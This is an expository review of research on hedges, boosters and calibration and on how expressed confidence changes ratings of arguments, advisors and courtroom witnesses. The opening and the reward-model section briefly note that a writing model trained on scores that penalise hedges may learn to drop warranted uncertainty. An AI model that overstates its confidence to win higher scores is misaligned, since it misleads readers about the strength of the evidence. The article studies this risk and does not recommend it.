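# How expressed confidence and hedging affect the scoring of arguments

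## What hedges, confidence and argument scores are

Hedging means stating a claim with less than full certainty, through words such as "perhaps", "probably" or "I think". The term entered linguistics in the early 1970s, and linguists have since described what such words do in conversation, in medicine and in scientific writing. Psychologists have asked whether listeners trust a speaker less for using them. More recently, computer science researchers have collected scores that people and language models gave to large numbers of arguments, and have used some of those scores to train programs that write. If scorers mark arguments down for the word "probably", training on their scores can push a program to leave the word out even when the evidence calls for it.

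### Hedges, boosters and plain statements

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the stated certainty of a claim. A booster, such as "clearly" or "undoubtedly", raises it. Either one is an epistemic marker, and a claim with neither is a plain statement. (Machine-learning papers often say "weakener" for a hedge and "strengthener" for a booster.)

Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, studied hedges and boosters in 240 research articles from eight disciplines and interviewed researchers about their own writing habits. Hyland says a hedge presents a claim as plausible reasoning rather than certain knowledge, which leaves readers room to disagree, while a booster expresses conviction and a kind of solidarity with readers. The researchers disagreed about which helps a writer more. A biologist warned that people who commit firmly to a position may not get published. The opposite view came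 up in the sociology interviews, where the best-known people were said to have taken extreme positions, while people in the middle write "suggest" and "no one knows their work".

Van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse* that anyone who makes a plain statement signals by default that they know it to be true, and that a hedge suspends that signal. Part of the evidence is that the reply "How do you know?" sounds natural after "The monstera wilted" but odd after "The monstera wilted, I think". Some philosophers dispute what such examples prove. But if the account is even roughly right, deleting a hedge leaves a strong claim rather than one that is neutral about its certainty.

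In work on how physicians talk to one another, Prince, Frader and Bosk separated hedges that change the content of a claim from hedges that change the speaker's commitment to it. Adding "sort of" to "His feet were blue" changes what is claimed about the feet, while adding "I think" keeps the claim but weakens the speaker's commitment to it. Markkanen and Schröder, who review this distinction in *Hedging*, doubt that it holds up well in real texts, since both kinds of hedge make a statement less definite and easier for the hearer to accept.

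"Probably" is hard to classify. In "the bypass probably reduces traffic", it can be part of the content, so that the claim is about the odds, or it can mark how far the speaker is willing to commit, much as "I think" does. Van Elswyk classes it with "I think", except where probability is itself the question. The answer "it probably does" is a hedge if the question was whether the bypass reduces traffic, but a direct answer if the question was whether it *probably* reduces traffic.

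Numbers do not fully remove the ambiguity. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) compared statements of the form "I am 90% sure" with "I think there is a 90% chance". Listeners inferred different reasoning from the two wordings when speakers used them about the same events. "Sure" suggested a feeling of knowing about the single case, and "chance" suggested that the speaker had considered how often such things happen.

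People also hedge to be polite. A colleague who says "I think you may have dropped a zero" can be certain of it. The linguists Brown and Levinson treat such hedges as a way to save the hearer's or the speaker's face. These hedges carry little information about the evidence, but software that counts hedges will usually include them. Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, identified hedges by matching arguments against word lists, with some syntactic rules to remove false hits. The method still marked "should" as a hedge in a sentence about having a right to decide on one's own flu vaccination, where the word expresses no doubt.

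### The qualifier in an argument

A hedge can also be part of the argument itself. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into more parts than the traditional premises and conclusion. The claim is what the speaker wants to establish, the data are the facts that support it, and the warrant is the general rule that permits the step from the data to the claim. In one of Toulmin's examples, the datum is that Petersen is a Swede, the claim is that Petersen is not a Roman Catholic, and the warrant is that a Swede can be taken to be almost certainly not a Roman Catholic.

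Warrants differ in strength. Some justify the word "necessarily", others only "probably" or "presumably". Toulmin called this word the qualifier. It indicates how strongly the data support the claim, given the warrant. Exceptions, such as the possibility that Petersen's parents came from Poland, belong to a separate part of the scheme called the rebuttal.

So a qualifier can be wrong, just as a datum can. "Petersen is necessarily not a Roman Catholic" is a bad argument even if Petersen turns out to be a Lutheran, because the data don't justify "necessarily".

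### Calibration

It usually takes many claims to judge whether a speaker chooses qualifiers well. The measure is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. Suppose a planner gives each of ten forecasts a 70% chance of coming true. If seven come true, the planner's confidence matched the results. If only four do, the planner was overconfident, and if all ten do, underconfident. But even a perfectly calibrated planner would see five or fewer of ten independent forecasts come true about 15% of the time, so a serious test needs far more than ten.

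A planner can also be calibrated without being able to tell a good scheme from a bad one. If 70% of the bypasses in a country work, for example, a planner who gives every bypass a 70% chance of working is calibrated.

A language model's wording can also be judged against its internal confidence, which researchers can estimate, for instance, from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with the facts, from "faithful calibration", which compares the model's wording with its internal confidence. A model that flatly states a falsehood to which it assigns a very high probability is faithfully calibrated but wrong. Faithful calibration is hard to achieve. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*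 (2026) covers 30 models and finds that, on classification tasks, reported and internal confidence were on average only weakly related across individual items, though the link was stronger on easy items.

### Kinds of argument score

An argument score is any number or ranking that a person or a program gives to an argument. The simplest kind is a rating. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) collected short arguments on eleven controversial topics, such as vegetarianism and doping in sport. They asked 15 to 17 people per argument whether, leaving their own opinion aside, they would recommend that a friend preparing a speech use it "as is". The score is the share who said yes. They also collected pairwise preferences, in which annotators saw two arguments for the same side and picked the one they thought most people would prefer.

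People agreed more when comparing pairs of arguments than when rating arguments one at a time. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42 for the pairs and 0.1 for the single ratings. Some of that gap arose because Toledo and colleagues chose pairs whose ratings already differed by at least 0.2. In 75% of the pairs, the preferred argument also had the higher rating, so the two methods measure related but different things. Comparing pairs can also take many more judgments, since a thousand arguments make 499,500 possible pairs. Asking each person to rate arguments on a continuous scale would avoid this, but *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) warns that each annotator would probably use the scale differently.

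Essay grades are another kind of argument score. The survey *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) lists separate collections of essays scored for organisation, for clarity of thesis and for strength of argument. An essay can score well on one of these and badly on another, and a hedge might raise the score for strength of argument while lowering the score for clarity of thesis.

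An argument can also be scored by whether it changed someone's mind, without anyone grading it. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changed their view. Quensel and colleagues compared a collection of these deltas with the speech-writer ratings from Toledo's group. Arguments with more hedges had slightly lower ratings, while replies with more hedges were slightly more likely to earn a delta. The two collections differ in length, setting and much else, so this does not prove that the hedges caused either result, but it is a reason not to assume that hedging has a single effect on argument scores.

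A language-model judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare texts. In *ArgBench*, for example, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) prompt models to label an argument's quality as low, medium or high, or to pick the better of two arguments, and then compare the answers with existing human labels. The usual test of such a judge is how well it agrees with people, so a judge that passes may also give higher scores to arguments that express certainty if those people did.

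Finally, a reward model turns human preferences into a target for training. Developers show people pairs of texts that answer the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a model to give each text a number, *r*, so that preferred texts tend to get higher numbers. In the standard formula, the chance that a person prefers text A to text B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and training adjusts the numbers until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Equal numbers mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.4 means about 60%. The finished reward model can score new text with no person present. Developers use it to train a second model, the writer: the writer produces text, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring text more likely next time. Suppose people prefer the boosted version of an argument to the hedged version 60% of the time, all else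 being equal. A reward model that fits those choices gives the boosted version a lead of about 0.4, and the writer's training then favours boosters wherever that lead holds.

Unlike any of these procedures, proper scoring rules score a stated probability by whether the claim came true. Under these rules, people get the best expected score by reporting their true belief.

### One argument in three versions

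Take an invented case. A council is deciding whether to build a bypass to cut traffic in the town centre. Ten comparable towns have built one. Three years later, traffic in the centre was lower in seven of them and back at its old level in the other three. With nothing else to go on, that warrants about 70% confidence. The argument could go to the council in any of these forms:

- **Plain:** "The bypass will cut traffic in the town centre. In seven of ten comparable towns, a bypass did."
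- **Boosted:** "The bypass will undoubtedly cut traffic in the town centre. In seven of ten comparable towns, a bypass did."
- **Hedged:** "The bypass will probably cut traffic in the town centre. In seven of ten comparable towns, a bypass did."

Each version has the same data and the same unstated warrant, that what happened in comparable towns is a guide to what will happen in this one. Only the qualifier changes. People attach quite different percentages to "probably", but it fits seven in ten far better than "undoubtedly" does. A careful reader can see that the boosted version is overstated by working out the three failures from the second sentence. Real arguments often omit the failures, and then the qualifier may be the only sign that there were any.

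Whether the hedge should change the score depends partly on what the score is for. The hedged version asserts less. If the road opens and traffic stays the same, the plain version was false but the hedged version was not. A speech-writer who wants a line to win the vote may find the hedged version less useful because it asserts less, and a rater in the study by Toledo and colleagues who marked it down would have been answering the question they were asked. But the hedged version is also the only one of the three that the evidence supports, so a teacher who grades reasoning should put it first, and so should a councillor who has to fund the road. Ignoring the hedge would be no fairer, since that treats "will" and "will probably" as the same claim.

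A low score for the hedged version can therefore penalise the speaker for saying less or for admitting doubt. A penalty for saying less applies to the weaker claim however confidently the speaker puts it, and can be reasonable if the scorer needs a strong claim. A penalty for admitting doubt applies to the speaker's manner even when the claim stays the same, and is much harder to defend because it penalises candour. An experimenter can measure this second penalty by keeping the stated probability the same and adding an admission of doubt, as in "There is a 70% chance that the bypass will cut traffic" and "I'm not sure, but I'd say there is a 70% chance that the bypass will cut traffic". Comparing the plain version with the hedged one cannot isolate it, because both penalties may contribute to the difference in scores.

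*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies that drew a similar distinction. The 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between advisors. Advisors who said they were "not sure" did worse than confident ones, but advisors who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one event "more likely" than another, did not. When participants had to choose, they picked the advisor who gave uncertain advice more often than the one who gave certain advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception: participants disliked it when advisors who otherwise seemed confident added a "probably". Perhaps they took the word as a comment on the advisor rather than on the odds. These findings about forecasts, where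 listeners may expect to hear odds, may not apply to debating speeches, where listeners may expect the speaker to commit to a position.

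## Experiments on confident advisors and witnesses

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge or accuracy. It is hard to study outside the laboratory because people who sound confident often do know more, though the link can be weak. Psychologists therefore invent advisors and witnesses whose confidence they can vary while keeping accuracy the same.

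### Overconfident stock advisors

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisors. Each advisor gave the chance that each of a series of stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated. The other predicted the same direction for every stock but with 15 percentage points more confidence, saying 80% where the first said 65%. Both therefore got the direction right on the same 18 of the 24 stocks, according to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident advisor, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

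The students also thought the overconfident advisor knew more. In the third experiment, they thought that advisor had made more correct calls, although both advisors had made the same number. Price and Stone took these results as evidence that people infer both knowledge and accuracy from confidence.

They also raised another possibility, that students simply found the bolder forecasts easier to tell apart. Bold forecasts have a further advantage when people judge them one at a time. Take 100 stocks that each have a 65% chance of rising. About 65 of them rise, and for each of those a forecast of 80% was nearer the truth than a forecast of 65%. Anyone comparing the advisors stock by stock will see the overconfident one win about 65 times. The trouble comes with the other 35, where the bold forecast misses by much more. One way to count this is to square the distance between the forecast and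 the outcome, with 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall, so that lower scores are better. The two averages are:

- calibrated advisor: 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² ≈ 0.23
- overconfident advisor: 0.65 × 0.20² + 0.35 × 0.80² = 0.25

So the moderate advisor, who is calibrated, does better overall but looks worse most of the time. Some students may have preferred the bold advisor for that reason, without using confidence as a cue, but this doesn't easily explain why they miscounted the correct calls. The design also doesn't show whether the students disliked the moderate advisor's manner or wanted a more informative estimate, such as 80% rather than 65%.

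### Confidence backed by knowledge

Following the more confident person makes sense if people who know more also sound surer. Thomas and McFadyen proposed this game-theoretic argument in 1995. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* that it requires speakers to show confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and speaker and listener to want the same outcome. Two friends choosing a restaurant want the same outcome, but a used-car dealer and a buyer do not, so the buyer has reason to discount the dealer's promise that a car is good for five more years.

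Pulford and colleagues tested whether knowledge makes people more confident and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs with a low partition between them. Both partners had the same nine photographs of suspects, and each had a police-style composite picture of the culprit that the other could not see. On the key trials, one partner's composite closely resembled the culprit, while the other's didn't closely resemble anyone. The partners talked for up to two minutes, and then each wrote down a choice. Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if they agreed on an innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

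Partners with the good composite reported more confidence in their choices, 70 against 57 on a scale of 0 to 100. The pairs agreed on the culprit in 61% of trials and on an innocent person in 32%. In a pilot study, people working alone with a poor composite picked the culprit 7% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had talked to a better-informed partner. The better-informed partners did slightly worse after talking, picking the culprit 66% of the time, against 73% for people working alone with a good composite in the pilot.

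The second experiment replaced the faces with simple shapes, which 82 participants had to match for size. Pairs now agreed on the right answer in 86% of trials and on the wrong one in 8%. But there were only two possible answers, and in a pilot, people with weak evidence had picked the right one 53% of the time, so in many of the trials where pairs agreed, neither person had to persuade the other.

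In a third experiment, 78 students worked in pairs, some face to face and others by instant messaging. Pairs agreed on the right answer in 85% of trials, and the channel made no significant difference. Students evidently did not need vocal or visual signs of confidence to tell which partner to follow, which suggests that the heuristic could also work on written arguments.

It is less clear which cue the listeners used. In the third experiment, people with strong evidence were the first to suggest an answer in 73% of trials. People who suggested answers first more often also persuaded their partners more often, whether their evidence was strong or weak. Pairs who used messaging seldom discussed confidence. Answering quickly may explain much of their influence, but a reader can't see how quickly a writer reached a conclusion. Pulford and colleagues also varied the evidence rather than the confidence,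 so a good description of a suspect's ears may have persuaded some people in the face task. The experiments are strong evidence that the better-informed partner usually prevails when both want the same thing, but weaker evidence that confident wording is the reason.

The third experiment also suggests how the heuristic can fail. When the evidence was weak, people who scored higher on dominance and lower on openness were more persuasive, but personality made no detectable difference when the evidence was strong.

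### Witnesses who make a mistake

Sounding sure can become a disadvantage when listeners learn that the speaker was wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made an error, saying that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half before the time the victim gave.

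Readers found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one when the witness had made no error, but less credible when the witness had made one. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when the prosecution witness had made the error but admitted uncertainty as when the witness was confident and had made no error. Each version had only about a dozen readers, but the second experiment, with 103 participants, found the same reversal. Two witnesses gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and participants at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unsure one more credible. The errors had nothing to do with who caused the accident, but participants could use them to judge how far to trust each witness's certainty.

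Tenney and colleagues' explanation, now known as the calibration hypothesis, is that listeners at first presume a speaker is sure when right and unsure when wrong, so they give weight to confidence. Once they can compare the speaker's confidence with the facts, they rely on that comparison instead. An unsure witness who makes a mistake has at least warned them that the claim might be wrong. *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun, 2008) reports two more experiments with opposing witnesses, in which neither confidence nor accuracy alone could explain whom people believed. It also mattered whether the witness had been justified in believing the mistaken claim.

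*Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) takes up that last point with two online experiments. Participants read statements from a confident and an unsure witness who both identified the same man as a passenger in a car. They rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and said whose statement they believed, then answered again after each of two new pieces of information. In the first experiment (108 people), they learned that both witnesses had identified the wrong man, and then that this man had an identical twin who was a friend of the driver. In the second (109 people), they learned that both witnesses were right, and then that neither could have seen the passenger's face.

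| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unsure witness | Believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both witnesses were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The man had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Experiment 2: statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both witnesses were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Neither could see the face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

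Good evidence reversed most of the drop in the confident witness's rating, which ended slightly below where it had started. Poor evidence lowered that witness's rating by more than a point, even though the identification was correct. Hedging made the unsure witness somewhat less credible at the start, but it also protected the witness's ratings, which barely changed in either experiment as more information came out.

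Participants learned about the evidence later, and not from the witness, so the experiments don't test whether a speaker who gives reasons from the start gets the same protection. A courtroom also draws people's attention to accuracy and evidence, as *Speaker trustworthiness* acknowledges, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary conversation.

### When feedback is free, missing or costly

Most of the students who compared stock advisors still preferred the overconfident one after learning how the stocks had done, but readers of the court cases turned against the overconfident witness. Sah and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how easy it was to check the speaker, and they designed two studies to test this.

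In the first study, 184 people estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $100. After each estimate, they saw a fictional advisor's ten-pound range and stated confidence in it, and could then revise their answer. Stated confidence averaged 95% for confident advisors and 30% for unsure ones. For the first five photographs, the advisor was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one.

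At the end, participants rated the advisor's credibility on a five-point scale. Accurate advisors scored 4.00 when confident and 3.67 when unsure, while inaccurate advisors scored 2.23 when confident and 2.84 when unsure. Confidence therefore lowered an inaccurate advisor's rating by nearly twice as much as it raised an accurate advisor's.

Sah and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the advice:

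movement = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A score of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a score of 1 usually means they adopted it. Accurate advisors averaged 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54. Confidence had no significant effect on how much people used the advice, though they thought less of overconfident advisors.

The second study, with 377 people, varied the feedback. Some participants learned for free after each photograph whether the advisor had been right. They again marked down the advisor who was confident and wrong, but this time they did not rate an accurate advisor significantly lower for being unsure. Other participants got no feedback. They rated confident advisors as more credible than unsure ones (3.54 against 3.20) and moved much further towards their advice (0.93 against 0.60). The advisor's accuracy made no difference to these participants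 because they had no way of knowing it.

A final group could buy feedback on the next photograph for one lottery ticket, when a perfect answer earned only two. They too moved further towards confident advisors than unsure ones (0.77 against 0.54), although they did not rate the confident advisors as significantly more credible. People with an unsure advisor bought feedback for an average of 1.58 of the five photographs, compared with 0.63 for people with a confident advisor. So people checked confident advisors less, including those who were wrong and most needed checking. Confidence had a large effect on movement among people who never bought feedback and no effect among those who did. But participants chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

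Some of this reliance on confidence is reasonable. An advisor who is 30% sure of a range is saying that the weight probably lies outside it, so a listener who believes this should adjust their own estimate less. The mistake is to assume that advisors who claim 95% confidence are being as honest as those who claim 30%.

To explain why the students in the stock experiments were not put off, Sah and colleagues suggest that the students had less reason to pay attention, since they made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake. The advisors in those experiments also exaggerated much less. An advisor who says 80% instead of 65% is harder to catch than one who claims 95% and is wrong five times in a row, so feedback may curb gross overconfidence but not the milder kind.

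Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, also point out that an adviser who is always right or always wrong gives people no reason to attend to the confidence attached to each piece of advice. They instead had 60 participants watch pairs of fictional advisers over 120 trials, with the correct answer shown each time. Participants then placed 60 bets on trials where the two advisers disagreed, seeing only the advice and the stated confidence. In one pairing, the advisers were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other overstated their confidence by about 15 points. The best strategy is to subtract the exaggeration, so a calibrated 70% should count for more than an inflated 80%.

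Participants did not reliably make that correction. They did take some account of calibration, since greater confidence increased an adviser's influence only when the adviser was also calibrated. The study had about 30 people in each condition before exclusions, so it could have missed a modest tendency to correct. But even with plenty of feedback, it seems easier to form an opinion of a speaker than to discount each claim by the right amount.

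### Uncertain advice and reflective listeners

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* found that people marked down advisors who said they were "not sure" but not those who gave odds or a range. Those studies asked people to rate advice or choose an advisor. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) measured whether people act on advice that comes with a range.

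Twelve studies with 17,615 participants tested whether people follow advice more often when it comes with a range. Most participants forecast sports results for a bonus. After making a forecast, each participant saw an advisor's best guess, such as that two football teams would score 45 points in total. About half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the advisor's. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice at least slightly more often when it included the range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The result did not depend on the quality of the advice or on whether people knew the advisor's record.

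Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a speaker who claims to know exactly what will happen may not be believable in an unpredictable world. Unlike "I'm not sure," a range also lets people check their own guesses, and anyone whose guess falls outside it has a reason to switch. The ranges in these studies came from past data, betting odds and working forecast models, and the advisor was usually a statistical model. The benefit may therefore be smaller for a person who makes up a range on the spot.

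The effect of confidence also depends on the listener. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively see a moderately confident advisor as more expert than a highly confident one. This held for financial advice, product performance and sport, though it appears to depend on how uncertain the situation looks. The finding appears to conflict with Price and Stone's third experiment, in which people who enjoy thinking hard seemed to favour the overconfident advisor more. The conflict may not be real, because enjoying thought is not the same trait as being reflective and the experiments used different materials. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that thoughtful judges are immune to the confidence heuristic.

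*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* also reports that advisors can seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence falls. This cue is sensible because a planner who gives some bypasses a 90% chance of success and others 50% at least claims to know which are more likely to succeed.

How a speaker conveys confidence may also matter. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues compared verbal and nonverbal confidence in 2019, and *Speaker trustworthiness* cites their work for the point that nonverbal signs such as gestures and posture are vaguer than words and commit the speaker to less. If so, a mistake should hurt a speaker's credibility less after a confident tone than after the word "undoubtedly". Writers can express confidence only in words, so a reader who finds an error can hold them to exactly what they wrote.

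### Arguments that nobody checks

Most people who score arguments are like the participants who got no feedback. They score a text by a stranger long before anyone could find out whether its predictions came true. People who rate machine-written answers often work under similar conditions. No later event would settle many of the claims in a debate about vegetarianism or doping. When a scorer could look up a fact, doing so takes time, which makes the task more like the condition in which participants had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback.

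The ratings from the second study by Sah and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much checking it would take to make false confidence a bad bet. With free feedback, sounding confident cost an advisor who was always wrong 0.59 points of credibility. With no feedback, it gained an advisor 0.34 points. If a share *c* of listeners check and the rest do not, the advisor who is always wrong still gains on average as long as

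0.34 × (1 − *c*) > 0.59 × *c*

which holds until about 37% of listeners check. When feedback had a price, people with confident advisors bought it for only about 13% of photographs. The estimate is crude, partly because confidence did not significantly raise credibility ratings in that condition, although it did move people's estimates.

Unlike this kind of advice, arguments come with reasons. Pulford and colleagues concluded that their pairs relied more on confidence when comparing shapes, where there was little to say, than when comparing faces, where they could discuss details. Participants in the second experiment of *Speaker trustworthiness* marked down a confident witness who was right, once they knew that the evidence was poor. A scorer can sometimes compare confidence with evidence in this way without waiting for the facts, as a careful reader of the boosted bypass argument could.

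In these experiments, people rated a speaker, chose an advisor or revised an estimate. None of them graded an argument, so the results don't establish whether scorers compare an argument's confidence with its evidence. If the results do carry over, boosters should raise scores most for arguments that state a firm conclusion and give little evidence for it, because scorers then have the least to check the confidence against.

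## Experiments on powerful and powerless speech

Most of the advisors and witnesses in the previous section stated how sure they were, but speakers also reveal doubt through small habits, such as "you know", "I guess" or a long "um". In the 1970s, researchers at Duke University noticed that these habits tended to occur together in court testimony and tested whether they counted against a witness. They called the combination powerless speech, a style with many hedges, hesitations and polite forms. Later researchers added tag questions, such as "isn't it?" at the end of a statement. Powerful speech has few of these features.

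### The Duke courtroom studies

In the summer of 1974, the anthropologist William O'Barr and colleagues recorded every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, collecting more than 150 hours of speech. *The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) describes a powerless and a powerful style of speech among the witnesses. Witnesses with the powerless style said "I think" and "kinda", filled pauses with "uh", called the lawyer "sir", and ended answers with the rising intonation of a question. They also used many intensifiers, such as "very", "definitely" and "surely". When asked how long the ambulance took, a witness might answer "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes" in the powerless style and "Twenty minutes" in the powerful style.

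The linguist Robin Lakoff had described a similar way of speaking as typical of many American women. Women in the Durham trials used the style more often than men, but its use also varied with social status. Poor and uneducated witnesses were the most likely to use it, while expert witnesses of both sexes used little of it. The Duke group therefore named the style after power rather than sex.

To measure the effect of powerless speech, the researchers took a woman's powerless testimony from a manslaughter trial and had actors re-record it. They then recorded a powerful version with most of the powerless features removed, and recorded both versions again with a man as the witness. They made the man's powerless version milder because they thought an exact copy would sound abnormal coming from a man.

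Ninety-six undergraduates each heard one of the four tapes. They learned that a critically ill patient had died shortly after an ambulance and a car collided, and that the family was suing for damages. The witness was a neighbour who had been riding in the ambulance. Afterwards, the students rated the witness on scales from −5 to +5:

| Average rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
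|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

Students rated the powerful witness more favorably on every question. Nine of the ten differences were statistically significant, and the tenth, on how convincing the woman was, narrowly missed significance. Students rated powerless witnesses about two points lower on competence and intelligence, and about one and a half points lower on the other qualities.

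"It seems like it was about twenty minutes" is a weaker claim than "twenty minutes", although Conley and colleagues say that the tapes contained the same facts. A juror has some reason to rely less on the weaker claim, which could justify part of the drop in how convincing the witness seemed. The lower ratings for intelligence are much harder to justify, because giving a rough figure for a half-remembered wait doesn't indicate low intelligence.

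The experiment also provides little evidence about hedges by themselves. The woman's powerless tape had 22 hedges and her powerful tape had 2, but the powerless tape also had 73 hesitations rather than 13, and 35 intensifiers rather than none. Hedges made up only about a sixth of the extra features the researchers counted on her powerless tape, and about a fifth on the man's. The powerless tapes also ran about two minutes longer.

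The intensifiers are a particular problem for comparing hedging with confidence, because words such as "definitely" and "surely" are boosters. The Duke researchers included them in the powerless style because a witness who uses them constantly may not seem serious without them. On the woman's tape, an intensifier came about every 16 seconds. So the students who heard a powerless witness heard far more of both hedges and boosters than the others did.

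Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr reported in 1978 that powerless language made witnesses less credible. O'Barr's book *Linguistic Evidence* (1982) covers this research and experiments on other features of testimony, such as overly formal speech and interruptions.

### Hedges without the hesitations

Written arguments rarely contain hesitations such as "um", so it matters whether hedges do any harm on their own. Hosman and Wright (1987), in *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation*, varied hedges and hesitations in a simulated trial. Speakers seemed most authoritative and most attractive when they used few of either. Hedges and hesitations also affected how guilty people thought the defendant was.

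Hosman (1989), in *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifies*, varied intensifiers as well as hedges and hesitations. Each feature separately affected how authoritative and sociable the speaker seemed, with no sign that one feature changed the effect of another. Only two kinds of message were rated significantly differently from the full powerless style. Both had few hedges and few hesitations, and one of them had many intensifiers. Removing hesitations but keeping hedges therefore made no detectable difference, though the study could have missed a small improvement.

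Intensifiers used alone seem to belong with the powerful style. *Powerful and Powerless Language Forms* (2006) compared a powerful message with separate messages containing hedges, tag questions or intensifiers. People judged the speaker most favourably when the message contained intensifiers and least favourably when it contained hedges. If that also holds for testimony, the uses of "definitely" on the Duke tapes may have hidden some of the damage that the hedges and hesitations did.

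These results mainly concern how people see a speaker, and a speaker can make a poor impression and still persuade. *Linguistic power and persuasion* (Holtgraves and Lasky, 1999) measured both impressions and persuasion. Participants listened to a persuasive message with or without frequent hedges, hesitations and tag questions. Those who heard the powerless version thought less of the speaker and the arguments, and were less in favour of the speaker's proposal. However, the experiment varied the three features together, much as the Duke tapes had.

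Experiments that isolated hedges have produced mixed results on persuasion. Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) found that a message with hedges persuaded people less than one without them. In *Hedges, Tag Questions, Message Processing, and Persuasion*, Hosman and Siltanen (2011) varied hedges, tag questions and argument quality. Tag questions and argument quality changed how people saw the speaker and the message, which in turn changed their attitudes, but hedges had no effect on persuasion. In a meta-analysis, Burrell and Koper (1998) concluded that powerless language tends to reduce persuasion, but their conclusion is about the style as a whole, not hedges alone, and it predates both experiments.

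Oba and Berger (2022), in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, suggest that the results conflict because researchers have treated all hedges as equivalent. Blankenship and Holtgraves, for example, put six hedges into the same message. If some of those made the message less persuasive and others didn't, the result depends on which ones the researcher chose.

### Why the style might weaken an argument

One explanation is that powerless speech makes the speaker seem less competent, so people give less weight to the speaker's recommendations. The large drops in perceived competence and intelligence in the Duke experiment fit this account. Another explanation is that phrases like "um" and "I guess" distract people from the arguments, which makes good arguments less persuasive.

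The two explanations make different predictions about weak arguments. If the style only makes people trust the speaker less, it should make weak arguments less persuasive as well as strong ones. If it distracts people, it should harm strong arguments most, and it might even help weak ones because listeners miss their faults. The speaker's apparent competence should also matter most to people who can't follow the arguments closely, since they have little else to judge by. Distraction, however, can only harm an argument that people would otherwise have followed.

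Areni and Sparks, in *Language power and persuasion*, tested a message about an invented electronics product. The powerless version produced less favourable attitudes in print as well as on video, so the style can do harm without a hesitant voice. It also led people to think more about the speaker. This fits both explanations, because people who are thinking about the speaker are forming an opinion of them and are not thinking about the product. Holtgraves and Lasky found lower ratings for both the speaker and the arguments, which also fits both explanations.

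Expressing doubt can also make people pay more attention. Scientific American's *The Upside of Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which a food critic's restaurant review was more persuasive when the critic expressed uncertainty. People expect experts to be sure, so an unsure expert surprises them and they read more carefully, which makes the review more persuasive if its arguments are good. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* also reports that the speaker's expertise changed the effect of hedges on how authoritative the speaker seemed, and the effect of hesitations on people's attitudes to the message. People who score arguments often know nothing about the author, and then a hedge can't surprise them in this way.

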